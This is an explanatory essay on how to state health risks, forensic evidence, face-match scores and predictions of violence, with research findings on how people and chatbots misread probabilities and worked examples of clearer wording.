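For a single risk, "10%" and "10 in 100" work about equally well, and giving both seems to add nothing. People tend to think a risk is higher when they read it as a count, especially if they are less comfortable with numbers. When a patient has to work out what a test result means, natural frequencies are better.

An AI system should give every risk the same denominator, as in "10 in 100" and "2 in 100", rather than write "1 in 10" and "1 in 50". Readers find the "1 in" form harder to understand, and it makes risks seem larger. To compare 1 in 50 with 1 in 100, they have to remember that the larger number means the smaller risk. In an American survey that Trevena and colleagues cite, a quarter of people could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. A denominator of 100 is also easier to remember than one of 10,000.

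A change in risk should be stated with the starting risk. A drug that "halves your risk" might lower it from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%, and the first benefit is ten times as large. *What Is My Cancer Risk?* (Waters, Sullivan and colleagues, 2009) cites evidence that even physicians can be more willing to prescribe a drug when told that it cuts deaths by about a fifth than when told that it lowers mortality from 7.8% to 6.3%.

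Waters and her co-authors also recommend giving the chance that the event will not happen, as in "5 in 100 women like you will get this cancer and 95 will not." Only two of the 39 websites did so. The evidence for this advice is mixed, though following it adds only a few words. People often choose differently when they read a survival rate instead of a death rate, but Trevena and colleagues report that the effect varies by medical situation.

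### Is 3% a high risk?

Doctors would consider a smoker with a 3% chance of lung cancer in the next six years to be at high risk, but laypeople tend to call anything below 20% low. The number alone may therefore reassure someone who should be worried, and adding a label such as "high risk" can correct this.

Labels help people use numbers. In one series of studies, people relied more on numbers about the quality of medical care when the numbers came with labels such as "poor" or "excellent". With labels, people with weak number skills were also less influenced by their mood. But a label can have too much influence. In another study, calling a test result "positive" or "abnormal" changed people's perceived risk and their plans more than the numerical result alone did, and it is unclear whether those changes were for the better.

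Sixteen of the 39 websites gave no number. Some researchers defend this when the aim is to change behaviour, since a smoker should quit whether his risk is 3% or 6%. Leaving out the number is harder to defend when a woman is deciding whether to have her breasts removed as a precaution, because she has to weigh the size of the risk against the drawbacks of the operation.

"High" also implies a comparison. A woman with a 5% risk of breast cancer over five years may not realize that this is above average for her age. Telling her this puts the number in context, but people who learn that their risk is below average may become less willing to protect themselves, so Waters and colleagues suggest comparisons with other people mainly for messages meant to persuade. If a chatbot uses a label, it can reduce the ambiguity by stating what the risk is compared with, as in "5% over five years, compared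 with about 2% for most women your age" (invented figures).

In the few studies that Trevena and colleagues found, adding a range such as "between 3% and 8%" made people worry more but had little effect on how large they thought the risk was. The evidence on whether patients understand ranges was limited and mixed. More than half of the cancer websites indicated in some way that their estimates were uncertain, but only two gave a range. A range seems most useful when its two ends would lead to different decisions. A patient who would accept a treatment at 3% and refuse it at 8% most needs to know that the risk could be either, which a single figure of 5% doesn't show.

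### "Common in men like you"

Chatbots can easily tailor a risk to the person who asks, and the group they name may affect how that person interprets the risk. Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, tested this with 141 Dutch people who had cancer or had survived it. Participants imagined that they had advanced colon cancer and were considering chemotherapy, then read about four side effects: fatigue, nerve damage, diarrhoea and changes in taste and smell.

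The text described the risk of two of the side effects for people in general, and the risk of the other two for people of the participant's own sex and age group with advanced colon cancer. Half of the participants read only "common" or "very common", and the other half also read "10 out of 100" or "40 out of 100". Everyone then estimated their own chance of having each side effect.

| Risk description | Words only | Words and number |
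|---|---|---|
| Common (10 in 100), people in general | 64.8% | 34.3% |
| Common (10 in 100), people like you | 70.1% | 32.9% |
| Very common (40 in 100), people in general | 71.0% | 53.5% |
| Very common (40 in 100), people like you | 78.9% | 54.0% |

Without numbers, people's average estimate was only about 7 points higher for "very common" than for "common", although "very common" stood for a risk four times as large. With numbers, the difference was 20 points, closer to the correct 30.

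When the text gave no number, naming the participant's own group raised the estimates by 5 to 8 points and made the risk seem more certain, although the wording didn't imply a higher risk. When the text included a number, naming the group had neither effect, but people still found the information more personally relevant. So "10 in 100 women your age" gets Marta's attention without inflating her sense of the risk, whereas "this is common in women your age" may alarm her without telling her anything useful.

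Participants who read "common" alongside "10 out of 100" still put their own chance of fatigue at about 33%. The word "common" may have raised their estimates, but the experiment had no numbers-only group to test this. Some participants may also have understood the figure but thought their own chance was higher, since about three quarters had already experienced fatigue.

### How a diagnosis differs from a forecast

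Most of this research concerns future events, but Marta is asking whether she has a disease now. She either has it or doesn't, and the 58% is the chatbot's estimate based on her symptoms and blood test. The estimate needs to specify a group of people but not a time period, which matters only for future events such as complications within ten years.

The chance of not having a disease also means something different from the chance of not developing one. If 90 of 100 people do not develop diabetes, those 90 have avoided a disease. But the 42 of 100 women with Marta's symptoms and test result who do not have the thyroid disease are still exhausted, and something else is causing it. Marta could mistake "There is a 42% chance that you don't have it" for a 42% chance that she is well.

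Several diagnoses may compete, and the most likely one can still be improbable. Suppose a chatbot gives a man with chest discomfort a 35% chance of acid reflux, a 25% chance of a strained muscle, a 20% chance of anxiety and a 20% chance of something else. Reflux is the most likely cause, but it is probably not the cause. If the chatbot says only that reflux is "most likely", he may not notice the difference. (The chances add up to 100% only if he has exactly one of these problems. A patient can have two.)

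A person can often reduce a future risk, for example by quitting smoking, and Waters and colleagues recommend telling people how. For a diagnosis, the equivalent is telling people how to find out whether they have the disease. Suppose a second blood test detects 95% of people with Marta's disease and wrongly flags 2% of people without it. Of 100 women in her position, 55 of the 58 who are ill would test positive, as would about 1 of the 42 who are not. A positive result would raise her chance of having the disease from 58% to about 98%, and a negative result would lower it to about 7%. These figures are invented, but they show why the test may matter more to her than the exact starting number, since she should take it whether that number is 50% or 65%.

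Asking the patient questions can sometimes provide some of the information a test would. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that lists the possible diagnoses and then asks the patient questions chosen to narrow them down. The system was substantially more accurate when it asked these questions than when it answered straight away.

### What people conclude after asking a chatbot

Many people now ask chatbots for a diagnosis. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. In a field experiment with real patients, *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that two thirds of the patients' messages to a chatbot described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or cause.

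A chatbot can be able to give the right answer without the user learning it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults one or two of ten medical scenarios each and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

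| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 91% to 99% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66% to 73% |
| Participants after the conversation | under 35% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Chatbot users chose the right action less than 45% of the time, about as often as the control group.

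Part of the loss came from what people typed. Bean and his co-authors read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The rest came after the chatbot answered. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking from the chatbot's suggestions. One of the doctors who ran the trial writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when the chatbot mentioned it.

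People often follow a chatbot that gives them a single clear answer. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 laypeople choose one of three diagnoses for a described patient, then played them a recorded recommendation from an "AI". Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted it and 1.2% of the time when it agreed, and agreement also made them more confident. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance to agree or disagree with whatever the participant chose, so they were not evidence of the patient's condition. The sample was small and drawn mostly from the researchers' acquaintances, but the result suggests that naming one diagnosis without its probability can persuade people whether or not it is right.

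Probabilities may help, though no trial cited here isolates their effect. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany how urgently a described patient needed care, before and after they saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Correct answers rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. For cases that needed no doctor, correct answers rose from 13% to 37% with Ada and fell from 16% to 8% with ChatGPT.

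Ada shows how many people with such symptoms have each condition, and ChatGPT did not. In separate interviews with 24 people, participants said Ada's numbers were helpful and missed them in ChatGPT's answers. But the two systems also gave different advice, which could explain the whole gap between them. Even with the numbers, one interviewee took a shortcut. After reading that a fracture, fifth on Ada's list, affected 4 out of 100 people, he decided to "go with the most likely" diagnosis. Other interviewees found a long list of possible illnesses so confusing that they decided to see a doctor quickly.

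Bean's participants used models from 2024. Today's models are much stronger, but stronger models do not always give better advice on where to seek care. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best model was right 74% of the time. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes understated how urgently a patient needed care. Neither study involved human users, so they can't show whether people now take away more of what a chatbot tells them.

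### One diagnosis, rewritten

Suppose Marta describes her symptoms and her test result, and the chatbot replies:

"Your symptoms are consistent with thyroid disease, which is common in women your age, and your family history puts you at high risk. Other possibilities include anaemia, sleep apnoea and depression. Thyroid disease carries a 10% risk of heart problems. I recommend resting if you can, seeing a doctor if you feel worse, and going to an emergency department if you have chest pain."

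A better chatbot would ask a few questions, such as whether the user's weight has changed and how well she sleeps, before naming any disease. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13,917 Fitbit users, randomly assigned people to chatbots that either interviewed them first or let them lead the conversation. Among participants who later reported a doctor's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. A chatbot counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among its top five, so the result doesn't show what users concluded. People don't seem to mind the delay. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 laypeople preferred a chatbot that asked for context to an ordinary one.

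If Marta's answers do not change the estimate, the chatbot could then say:

"The most likely cause of your tiredness is thyroid disease, but this is not certain. Of 100 women in their forties with your symptoms and a positive screening test, about 58 have it. The other 42 are tired for another reason, most often anaemia or poor sleep. A second blood test can usually confirm or rule out thyroid disease, so please ask your doctor for one this week. If you get chest pain before then, go to an emergency department."

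The count replaces "consistent with" and "common", because Vromans's participants greatly overestimated risks described only in words. It also identifies the group it refers to, which the fluoxetine patients had to guess. The revised answer omits "high risk" because the phrase had no number or standard of comparison, and Marta could have taken it as a second reason to think she was ill. The alternatives now come with a rough share of the cases, since Bean's participants could not tell which of a chatbot's suggestions to believe. Röthlingshöfer's results are a reason to keep the alternatives, because a single named disease might have persuaded Marta too easily.

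The original reply also gave Marta three things to do. *CARE-Bench* calls this a mixed action signal and recommends against combining self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions in one long answer. The new version has one main instruction and a short safety warning.

A chatbot that gives a patient a diagnosis should not add that it has become more confident after hearing her answers. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), an AI interviewed patients at a primary care clinic. Its confidence rose during the conversations but was unrelated to whether its diagnoses were right.

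The chatbot can wait until the second test to mention the 10% risk of heart problems, because that risk applies only to people who have the disease. If the result is positive and Marta asks what to expect, the chatbot can give the group, the period and both outcomes: "Of 100 women treated for this disease, about 10 develop a heart problem within ten years and 90 do not."

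## How should evidence of guilt be stated?

A second blood test can usually settle whether Marta has the disease, but few accusations are that easy to settle. Owen, an invented student, has handed in an essay that his teacher thinks a chatbot wrote. She runs it through a text detector, a program that tries to identify machine-written text, and the detector flags it. She then asks a chatbot how likely it is that Owen cheated.

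Suppose the detector flags 90% of machine-written essays and 1% of essays that students wrote themselves. A flag is then 90 times as probable if a machine wrote the essay as if Owen did. This number is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. It measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim, not how probable the claim is. Many forensic scientists insist on this distinction. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) lists forensic and statistical bodies in Britain, continental Europe, Australia and the United States that want experts to state evidence as likelihood ratios.

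### From a flag to a probability

To get from the likelihood ratio to the probability that Owen cheated, the teacher also needs to know how common cheating is. The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

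If 5% of students hand in machine-written essays, the odds that an essay is machine-written are 5 to 95, or about 0.053, before it is flagged. Multiplying those odds by 90 gives about 4.7, which is a probability of 83%. If only 1% of students do, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 0.91, which is a probability of 48%. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 essays.

| Share of essays written by a machine | Machine-written and flagged | Human-written and flagged | Share of flagged essays written by a machine |
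|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |

The flag is equally strong evidence in every row. A teacher who knows only that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays may conclude there is only a 1% chance that Owen wrote his. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, a form of base-rate neglect that confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. In a school where 1% of essays are machine-written, the chance that Owen wrote his flagged essay is 52%.

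The fallacy can also occur with likelihood ratios. The teacher may misread the correct statement "a flag is 90 times more likely if a machine wrote the essay" as "it is 90 times more likely that a machine wrote the essay". The second statement sounds almost the same, but it is false and would make the probability about 99%.

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, also describe the opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy. If one person in a million has a certain DNA profile, more than 300 people in the United States may have it, and a lawyer might argue that a match therefore proves nothing about his client. But the match rules out nearly everyone else in the country, and other evidence may rule out the others who share the profile.

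Even proof that a machine wrote the essay would not show that Owen cheated, since his teacher may have allowed chatbots. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, separates questions about where a trace came from, what someone did, and whether they committed an offence. Experts can help with the first two but must leave the third to the court. A text detector addresses only where the text came from.

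### "Weak" evidence

Experts often put likelihood ratios into words. The table compares a 2009 British scale from the Association of Forensic Science Providers with the Regulator's new scale, which is for evidence backed by limited or no data.

| Likelihood ratio | 2009: the evidence provides... | 2026: the observations are... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | weak or limited support | no more probable |
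| 3 to 10 | weak or limited support | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | moderate support | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong support | much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong support | very much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong support | (not covered) |
| Over 1 million | extremely strong support | (not covered) |

On the 2009 scale, the flag on Owen's essay gives "moderate support" to the claim that a machine wrote it. On the new scale, the flag is "more probable" if a machine wrote the essay than if Owen did. Morrison and colleagues argue that only the second wording expresses a likelihood ratio. But none of the 17 papers they reviewed tested that wording on laypeople, who could easily mistake it for "it is more probable that a machine wrote the essay".

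Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) tested the older wording in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*. They gave mock jurors a forensic report that incriminated a defendant. In one version, the evidence was 4.5 times more likely if his shoe had made a mark than if it had not. A juror who had put the chance of guilt at 20% should then have raised it to about 53%, assuming that whoever left the mark was guilty. Jurors who saw the number became slightly more convinced of his guilt, but those who read the equivalent phrase, "weak or limited" support, became less convinced. According to Perkins's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, more than half of the participants reacted this way.

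Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. In a follow-up study, they compared four ways of stating the strength of the evidence. Morrison and colleagues report how many people in each group treated weak evidence against the defendant as evidence in his favour:

| How the expert stated the strength | Share showing the effect |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
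| Words with the full scale | 32% |
| A number | 13% |

Jurors may expect the prosecution to present its best evidence, and so take "weak" to mean that it has nothing better. This would also explain why jurors did not become more convinced of the defendant's guilt when the expert reported weak support for his innocence.

A chatbot that writes "there is weak evidence that your colleague lied" could make the user trust the colleague more, even though the evidence counts slightly against him. "This makes it slightly more likely that he lied" makes the direction of the change clear, but the user still needs to know how likely it was before.

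### Three descriptions of the same match

Stating evidence as numbers causes other problems. Thompson and Newman asked 541 Americans to judge an invented rape case. The victim could not identify the defendant, who had a credible alibi. When participants first read that the forensic tests were inconclusive, only 3.6% voted to convict.

They were then asked to suppose that the tests had linked Kelly to the scene. Some were told that his DNA was consistent with a trace on the victim's bathroom tap, and others that his shoe was consistent with a print on the floor. The expert described the strength of the match in one of three ways. The table gives the wording for the weaker DNA evidence. In the stronger version, "million" replaced "hundred" and "very strong" replaced "moderate".

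| Format | What the expert said, in short | Did stronger evidence raise the conviction rate? | Accepted a statement containing the prosecutor's fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match probability | One person in a hundred has a consistent profile | Yes | 78% |
| Likelihood ratio | The results are a hundred times more likely if the DNA is Kelly's than if it is a random person's | No | 86% |
| Words | The evidence offers moderate support | No | 26% |

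Participants also convicted Kelly more often when the evidence was DNA (about 24%) than when it was a shoeprint (10%), although the expert gave the same figures for both.

When participants rated the chance of guilt on a scale with tenfold steps, a likelihood ratio of a million moved them about as far as a ratio of 100 should have. Some of this caution was reasonable, because the expert's figure covered only the risk of a coincidental match. Suppose the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one case in 1,000 and someone plants evidence in one case in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is then roughly 1 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.001 + 0.0001), or about 900. Lowering the chance of a coincidence from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change this result, because the other two risks are much larger.

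Thompson and Newman did this calculation using each participant's own estimates of the three risks. By that standard, participants gave the DNA about the right weight and the shoeprint too little. But those who had to state odds in their own numbers barely changed their minds. The median change was what a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would justify.

The comparison in the last column of the table, which seems to favour words, was unfair to the two numerical formats. The false statements used numbers and resembled what the expert had said in those formats, so participants may have accepted them because they sounded familiar. In a later study that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, 84% of people who had read only words also accepted a statement containing the fallacy.

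People commit the fallacy less often when nobody suggests it to them. In two studies that inferred it from participants' own estimates, between 2% and 17% of each group appeared to have committed it. This is reassuring about jurors, but less so about chatbot users, because many of them will probably accept the fallacy if the chatbot itself says "there is only a 1% chance that Owen wrote this". They may not notice their confusion, since Thompson and Newman's participants rated their understanding of the evidence at 6 out of 7 on average.

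### Does an explanation help?

An expert could explain what a likelihood ratio means before giving one. Thompson, Grady and Morrison tested this in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (2025), using videos of an expert testifying about whether a voice was the suspect's. The expert gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000, with or without an explanation. Participants stated the odds before and after the testimony, so the researchers could calculate how much weight each person gave it.

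| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Updated as Bayes' rule requires | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Gave an answer that fits the prosecutor's fallacy | 13% | 17% |

These figures leave out people who started from even odds and gave the answer that, at those odds, fits both Bayes' rule and the fallacy.

Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the explanation improved understanding. Exact agreement with Bayes' rule is a demanding test, and a low answer does not always show confusion, because participants who thought less of the expert's testimony sensibly gave it less weight. But the problem also appeared in the experiments that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, where a stated likelihood ratio of a million often had less effect than a ratio of ten should have. They conclude that the existing research cannot show which format is best.

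### "A 93% match"

Sometimes the person who has to decide sees a percentage that is neither a likelihood ratio nor a probability of guilt. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that represents Dillon in a lawsuit against the police. The details below come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) and are one side's allegations. The city of Jacksonville Beach said it does not comment on pending litigation, according to an article carried by News From The States.

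A sheriff's sergeant ran photos of the suspect through a face-search program and emailed the result to the investigator. The investigator wrote in his notes, and later in the warrant application that the judge read, that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon."

The 93% score measures how similar the two photos are after the program has converted each face into a numerical code. It does not mean there is a 93% chance that Dillon was the man, though a reader could easily think so. To turn the score into a likelihood ratio, someone would need to know how often photos of the same person score that high and how often photos of different people do.

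The number of photos searched matters too. One Florida police database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If one photo in a million resembled the suspect as closely as Dillon's did (an invented rate), a search of that database would turn up about 38 lookalikes. The suspect's own photo might not be in the database. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant didn't tell the investigator how many other candidates the search had returned.

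The judge also read that a restaurant manager had picked Dillon's photo from a set of six. The manager wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Her choice added little evidence against him, although it looked like independent confirmation. The program had selected Dillon because he resembled the suspect, and police had chosen the other five photos because they resembled Dillon, so the manager was likely to pick him even if he was innocent. The Regulator warns experts about this kind of double counting.

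The investigator left out facts that weakened the case against Dillon. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived hundreds of miles away, and licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. The police department's own policy described face-search results as "strictly investigative leads", but no one told the judge this.

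The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches. In one of the most recent, Jalil Richardson of North Carolina spent nearly three months in jail in an auto theft case before a Florida prosecutor dropped the charges in May 2026.

A safer report of Dillon's result would have put the limits next to the score: "The search returned 20 people who resemble the man in the video, including Robert Dillon. His score of 93 measures how similar the photos are, not how likely he is to be the man. The search returns lookalikes even if the man is not in the database." (The number of people is invented.) The same problem would arise if a text detector labelled Owen's essay "93% AI", because his teacher could read that as the probability that a machine wrote the essay, the share of it that a machine wrote, or a score with no direct meaning.

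### Who should supply the starting odds?

Expert witnesses normally state only the likelihood ratio. The Regulator advises them to add that strong support for a claim does not by itself make the claim more likely than the alternative, because that also depends on the other evidence. The expert has not heard all of that evidence and should not see some of it, such as a suspect's previous convictions, because it could bias her analysis. If she included her own view of the case in her answer, the jury might also count the same facts twice.

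These are good reasons in a courtroom, where a judge or jury hears the rest of the case, but Owen's teacher has no jury. If the chatbot tells her only that the likelihood ratio is 90, she has to combine it with the starting odds herself, which few people in the experiments did correctly. She may also start with the wrong odds. Many participants in the voice study began with even odds, perhaps because of how the researchers asked the question. If the teacher did the same, she would be assuming that half of all students hand in machine-written essays, and the flag would then raise the probability that Owen's essay was machine-written to 99%.

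But the chatbot cannot determine the right starting odds either. It has no figures for this school, and the teacher may have good reasons for suspecting Owen in particular. If it answers "83%" based on an unstated assumption of 5%, she cannot tell how much of that figure comes from the detector and how much from a guess.

The best compromise is for the chatbot to show the answer that each of several starting rates produces. A teacher who already distrusts Owen could still choose the highest rate, but Owen could then challenge her choice. The evidence for this approach is limited. In one study that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, some jurors received a chart that converted every starting probability into a final one. About 9% of them still appeared to commit the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 8% of those without the chart. However, jurors with the chart had to find the right line among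 many, while a chatbot can give two or three relevant results in a sentence.

The teacher should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she suspects Owen because his essay reads like a chatbot's, the detector may have flagged it for the same reason. Raising the starting rate to 20% because of the style and then multiplying the odds by 90 would exaggerate the evidence. A reason unrelated to style, such as Owen being unable to explain his own argument, would not have this problem.

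All of this assumes that someone has measured how often the detector is wrong. If the teacher instead asks the chatbot to judge the essay by reading it, the chatbot may have no error rates to report. Human experts who lack such data are not very reliable. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features of handwriting were and were off by an average of 20 percentage points. Martire, Edmond and colleagues argue in *On the likelihood of “encapsulating all uncertainty”* that a likelihood ratio based on personal judgment is open to all the errors of human memory and perception. The Regulator tells experts without data to use words instead of a number and to state that they are relying only on experience. Likewise, a chatbot should not invent a likelihood ratio for its impression of an essay.

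With measured error rates, it could tell the teacher:

"This detector flags about 90 of every 100 machine-written essays and 1 of every 100 that students wrote themselves. The flag alone doesn't show whether Owen wrote his essay. If 1 in 100 essays at your school is machine-written, about 48% of flagged essays are machine-written. If 5 in 100 are, that share rises to about 83%. These figures don't account for his drafts or his explanation, so I suggest asking him for both before you decide."

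## How should a prediction of violence or a judgment of intent be stated?

Owen's teacher wants to know about something that has already happened, and Owen's drafts may settle it. It is harder to tell a psychiatrist who is considering whether to discharge a patient what the patient will do, or to tell a woman who suspects her partner of lying what he was thinking.

### Twenty percent, or 20 out of 100

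In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely psychiatric patients were to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law and received 409 replies.

In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, a later review by the same lead author, Slovic, Peters and colleagues report that the wording of another expert's estimate for a patient called Mr. Jones changed what clinicians decided after reading it.

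| How the expert stated the risk | Clinicians who refused to discharge him |
|---|---|
| Patients like Mr. Jones have a 20% chance of committing a violent act | 21% |
| Of every 100 patients like Mr. Jones, 20 will commit a violent act | 41% |

Both statements refer to patients like Mr. Jones, so the clinicians learned nothing new about his reference class from the count. Follow-up studies suggest that the difference came from what they pictured. A percentage brought to mind one person who would probably harm nobody, while the count brought to mind images of violent patients, such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone."

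People tend to picture the 20 who attack someone and forget the 80 who don't. The review describes a similar mistake in a game where people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10, although they knew the odds were worse.

In *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, counts and vivid descriptions of the violence both led to more cautious decisions, but only among those who worked in forensic facilities. A chatbot's users may react like either group.

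These results seem to contradict the usual advice to use counts. Most of the clinicians interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of clinicians’ strategies to communicate risks to patients* preferred counts because patients find them easier to understand. But natural frequencies help mainly when the listener has to combine a base rate with a test result. The 20% for Mr. Jones needs no further calculation, so stating it as a count may only make the violence easier to picture.

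The experiment can't show which clinicians made better decisions. Keeping a man in hospital because of a 20% risk may be wise or unfair, depending on how serious the violence would be and what else could prevent it. Some clinicians may have been too relaxed because they saw the percentage, and others too fearful because they saw the count.

Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of research on jurors, advises experts to present risk in several formats so that jurors do not overestimate it. A simpler option for a single risk is to give the percentages for both outcomes: "About 20% of patients like Mr. Jones commit a violent act within six months of discharge, and about 80% do not." These experiments did not test that sentence, but it at least mentions the patients who do not commit a violent act, whom the count leaves out.

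The expert's number may also depend on the answer scale he is given. Clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale offered more choices at the low end, and instruction in making such judgments did not remove the effect. A chatbot that repeats a clinician's 20% should therefore say that the figure is a clinician's judgment, unless it comes from records of what similar patients did.

### What does "high risk" stand for?

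Many risk reports use a label instead of a number. Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008), in *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication*, found that 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about what terms such as "high risk" mean. Even one clinician may apply a label inconsistently, because in the Mr. Jones studies, clinicians who read "10 out of 100" rated him as more dangerous than those who read "10%". A judge or a relative is even less likely to guess the intended risk.

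The label "high risk" can also stand for very different rates of violence. In an invented example, two tools each give that label to the highest-scoring tenth of the people they assess. In the first tool's group, 30% of people commit a violent offence within two years, compared with 60% of those labelled high risk. In the second tool's group, the figures are 3% and 12%. The people the second tool labels high risk have four times their group's average risk, but 88% of them will not commit a violent offence in that time.

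The label can harm someone in that 88%. *Risky Business*, an article on the consequences of predicting violence, warns that a mistaken "high risk" label can lead to confinement or a longer sentence and further stigmatize the person. Readers may also miss the nuance an evaluator intended, partly because many laws require a yes-or-no decision.

Developers of newer tools often recommend probabilities instead of risk bands. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* describes FoVOx2, a tool for predicting violence by forensic psychiatric patients, and warns that low, medium and high bands hide differences in risk. The tool is moderately accurate. If we pick one patient who later became violent and one who did not, it gives the first a higher risk about 77% of the time.

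Clinicians seem to like percentages too. *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* reports interviews about a suicide risk tool in which 11 clinicians (73%) preferred percentages to labels. Some said labels were misleading. But the clinicians also wanted guidance on what the percentages meant.

*Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation* recommends comparing a patient's risk with that of named groups. For example, it might be higher than the general population's, similar to that of other outpatients, and lower than that of patients typically admitted to the ward. Clinicians find this easier than predicting a rare event, but as with health risks, the comparison needs a number beside it: "About 12% of people with his score commit a violent offence within two years, compared with 3% of everyone this tool assesses."

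### Alarms about pupils

In October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a ride home after football practice at a Baltimore County high school when an AI system mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). According to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, school officials checked the footage, recognized the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but police came anyway. The students allege in a lawsuit that at least six patrol cars arrived, that some officers had drawn their guns, and that police handcuffed and searched them.

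Other systems monitor what pupils write and read. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such monitoring. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six mentioned a team of people who review the flags. The paper also notes that there is little research on whether the systems work.

Published false-alarm figures are scarce. *Your Kids Are Being Watched* (Jackson, 2026) cites a finding by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the monitoring program GoGuardian produces more false alarms than accurate alerts. The program flagged Bible verses because they contained the word "naked".

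As with screening tests, most alarms can be false when real cases are rare. If 10 of 100,000 messages are real threats, a program might catch 9 of them but wrongly flag one in every 1,000 harmless messages. That adds about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of the program's alarms are real.

An 8% chance of a real threat is still reason enough to check quickly. The alert should therefore ask for a check without announcing a threat: "The software flagged an object that looks like a gun. Nobody has reviewed the footage yet. About 8 in 100 alerts like this one have been real, so please look at the video now." (The rate is invented, and a school without such records should say that it has none.)

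### How well can a model spot a lie?

Researchers can often check a prediction of violence against later arrests or hospital reports, but they rarely have such a record of intent. Someone who wrote something false may have been lying, mistaken or joking, and often only that person knows which.

This makes research on lie detection difficult. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that detect lies in text. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify. About a quarter relied on evidence such as court decisions or other people's impressions to infer who had lied.

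Across these studies, the programs were right 74.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell by nearly 5 percentage points when researchers tested a program on a new dataset, and in some studies it fell to the level of guessing when the topic changed. Large language models did slightly worse than simpler methods, although the review covers research only up to March 2025.

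*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models made 39,200 judgments about 700 statements, such as hotel reviews and interviews with students who denied cheating, and were right 54.6% of the time.

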